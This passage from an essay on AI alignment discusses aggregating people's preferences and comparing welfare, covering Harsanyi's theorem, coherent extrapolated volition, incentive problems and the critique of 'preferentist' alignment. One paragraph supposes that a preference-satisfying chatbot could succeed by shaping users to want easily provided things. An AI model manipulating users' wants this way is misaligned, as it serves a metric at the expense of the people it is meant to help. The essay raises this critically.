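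The ratings may not concern welfare. A rater who marks an answer as more helpful or less offensive is applying a standard, and needn't think that the answer would make his own life better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods often treat such judgements as the person's overall preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem as a design for AI

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes that a powerful and well-meaning AI should put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them up. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The post puts the AI in the place of society in Harsanyi's theorem and replaces Pareto indifference with two assumptions: the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and everybody agrees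 about at least one pair of options. From these it derives the same weighted sum of utilities as Harsanyi.

The post uses this to argue against making the AI value equality for its own sake, since such an AI might choose something that everyone thinks is worse. The argument is valid, but it relies on applying the Pareto principle to lotteries, which defenders of equality can reject. The theorem also doesn't supply a common scale for comparing people's welfare. One reader raised the problem of a "utility monster", a being who gains far more from resources than anyone else and so gets nearly everything. The post's author answered that the AI could multiply the monster's utility by a small number. But the same operation could shrink the claim of a severely ill person who really does gain more from help than others, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

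Another reader asked what would happen if the AI also had to leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight over it. An AI that picked one would leave the other with no chance, so it would have to toss a coin, which gives each a 50% chance. But, as in Diamond's kidney example, an AI that satisfies the vNM conditions can't prefer the coin toss to both of its results. The difficulty here concerns bargaining as well as fairness, since people who expect to lose would have reason to stop the project.

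One suggestion was to toss the coin first and then build an AI that follows the winner's wishes. The reader replied that this AI would no longer represent what the two agents jointly wanted.

The post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and acknowledges that otherwise someone could raise the total by creating, destroying or modifying people. Harsanyi's observer only imagines people and can't affect them, but a chatbot that aims to satisfy its users' preferences talks to them every day, and could succeed by encouraging them to want things that are easy to provide.

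### What a system could do better than a person

A language model has learned from the writing of people who have been on dialysis, raised children or lived in poverty. No single observer has had all these experiences, and such testimony is what helps people most when they judge a life they haven't lived. The model has no thirst or pain of its own to project onto others, but it has something similar, the default answer it gives when it knows nothing about a person. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of "twins", models imitating particular people, were closer to the default answers than to those of the people they imitated. Compared with those people, the twins also gave answers more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

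A system can also question its users directly. People's own earlier answers were much better evidence than anything the model inferred, so a system that asks each user a few relevant questions should predict that user's ranking better than one that relies on a profile. It can do this for millions of people, which no official could.

Outsiders can audit an AI system more thoroughly than they can audit a person. They can give it the same case a thousand times, swap only Ana's and Ben's nationalities, and see whether the verdict changes. This tests directly for the anonymity that Arrow's and Harsanyi's rules require. A human official would notice the repetition and might hide a bias. Mazeika and colleagues' study is one such audit, and the dispute about it shows that auditors can disagree about what they have found. Such tests can reveal that a system treats like cases differently, but not whether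 a difference in treatment is correct when two people's lives really differ.

### Exaggeration, correctness and consent

Harsanyi's observer knows what people want, but a real system has to rely on what they say or do, and they have reasons to mislead it. In the original example, the sum of welfare is 8 in x and 9 in y. If Ana reports 6 for x instead of 4, x wins by 10 to 9. If Ben then reports 12 for y, y wins by 12 to 10, and the two can keep exaggerating without limit.

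Scoring everybody's best option 1 and worst option 0 stops this escalation but not all exaggeration. Suppose there is a compromise z. Ana's true scores are 1 for x, 0.6 for z and 0 for y, and Ben's are 1 for y, 0.7 for z and 0.2 for x. The compromise wins with a total of 1.3, ahead of x with 1.2 and y with 1. If Ana claims that z is worth only 0.3 to her, its total falls to 1 and her favourite wins. Observing behaviour instead of asking doesn't remove the problem, because users who learn that complaints count as evidence of need can complain more. Economists call this problem incentive incompatibility, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among their objections to aggregating preferences.

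Developers can check a prediction about Ana by asking her, but they can't use this method to check whether she is worse off than Ben. If they train the system on people's judgements about who is worse off, it will learn the judgements of whoever they asked, and well-informed people may disagree, as Broome's academic and financial adviser do. A system that reports a single answer hides this disagreement. The system could instead report a comparison only when many observers agree on it, as Pivato suggested for a jury, and leave the other pairs of people unranked.

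A chatbot company that fixes the ratios between its users' scales decides how much each user counts, and few users will know this, so few can have agreed to it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest using the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot deliberate and then decide. They simulated one by having a language model answer on behalf of people with characteristics from US census data. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the result, and its agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73% to 91%. This shows that developers can change a model's comparisons. But no real people deliberated or consented, and the simulated citizens' answers were subject to the same errors as the digital twins'.

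### The case against starting from preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions that the proposal rests on. The approach they call "preferentist" treats people as maximising a utility function, takes expected utility as the standard of rationality, and aims AI systems at satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choice, and may find that some values can't be traded off. Someone who has to choose between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no settled ranking for a system to discover. If Ana is in this position, her own ranking is incomplete, which violates the vNM conditions before anyone compares her with Ben. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so a system that serves "Ana's preferences" has to decide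 which ones.

Harsanyi could reply that only people's true preferences count. But a system needs a standard to correct a user's actual preferences. If that standard comes from its developer, the developer's values replace the user's, as happened with the observer who dismissed both dietary laws. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that combined preferences may not reflect welfare or what is morally acceptable.

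"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than the preferences of humanity as a whole. The people the system affects should negotiate these standards, which could differ from one system to another. An assistant helping Ana write a letter, for example, would not have to decide whether she is better off than Ben.

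A system that allocates kidneys or public housing could avoid estimating anyone's welfare if the people affected agreed on a rule for it to apply, such as medical urgency, time on the waiting list or a lottery. But when they negotiate the rule, they will want to know whom it leaves worst off and how much others gain from it. They will have to make those comparisons themselves, perhaps using a system's predictions about individual lives as evidence.
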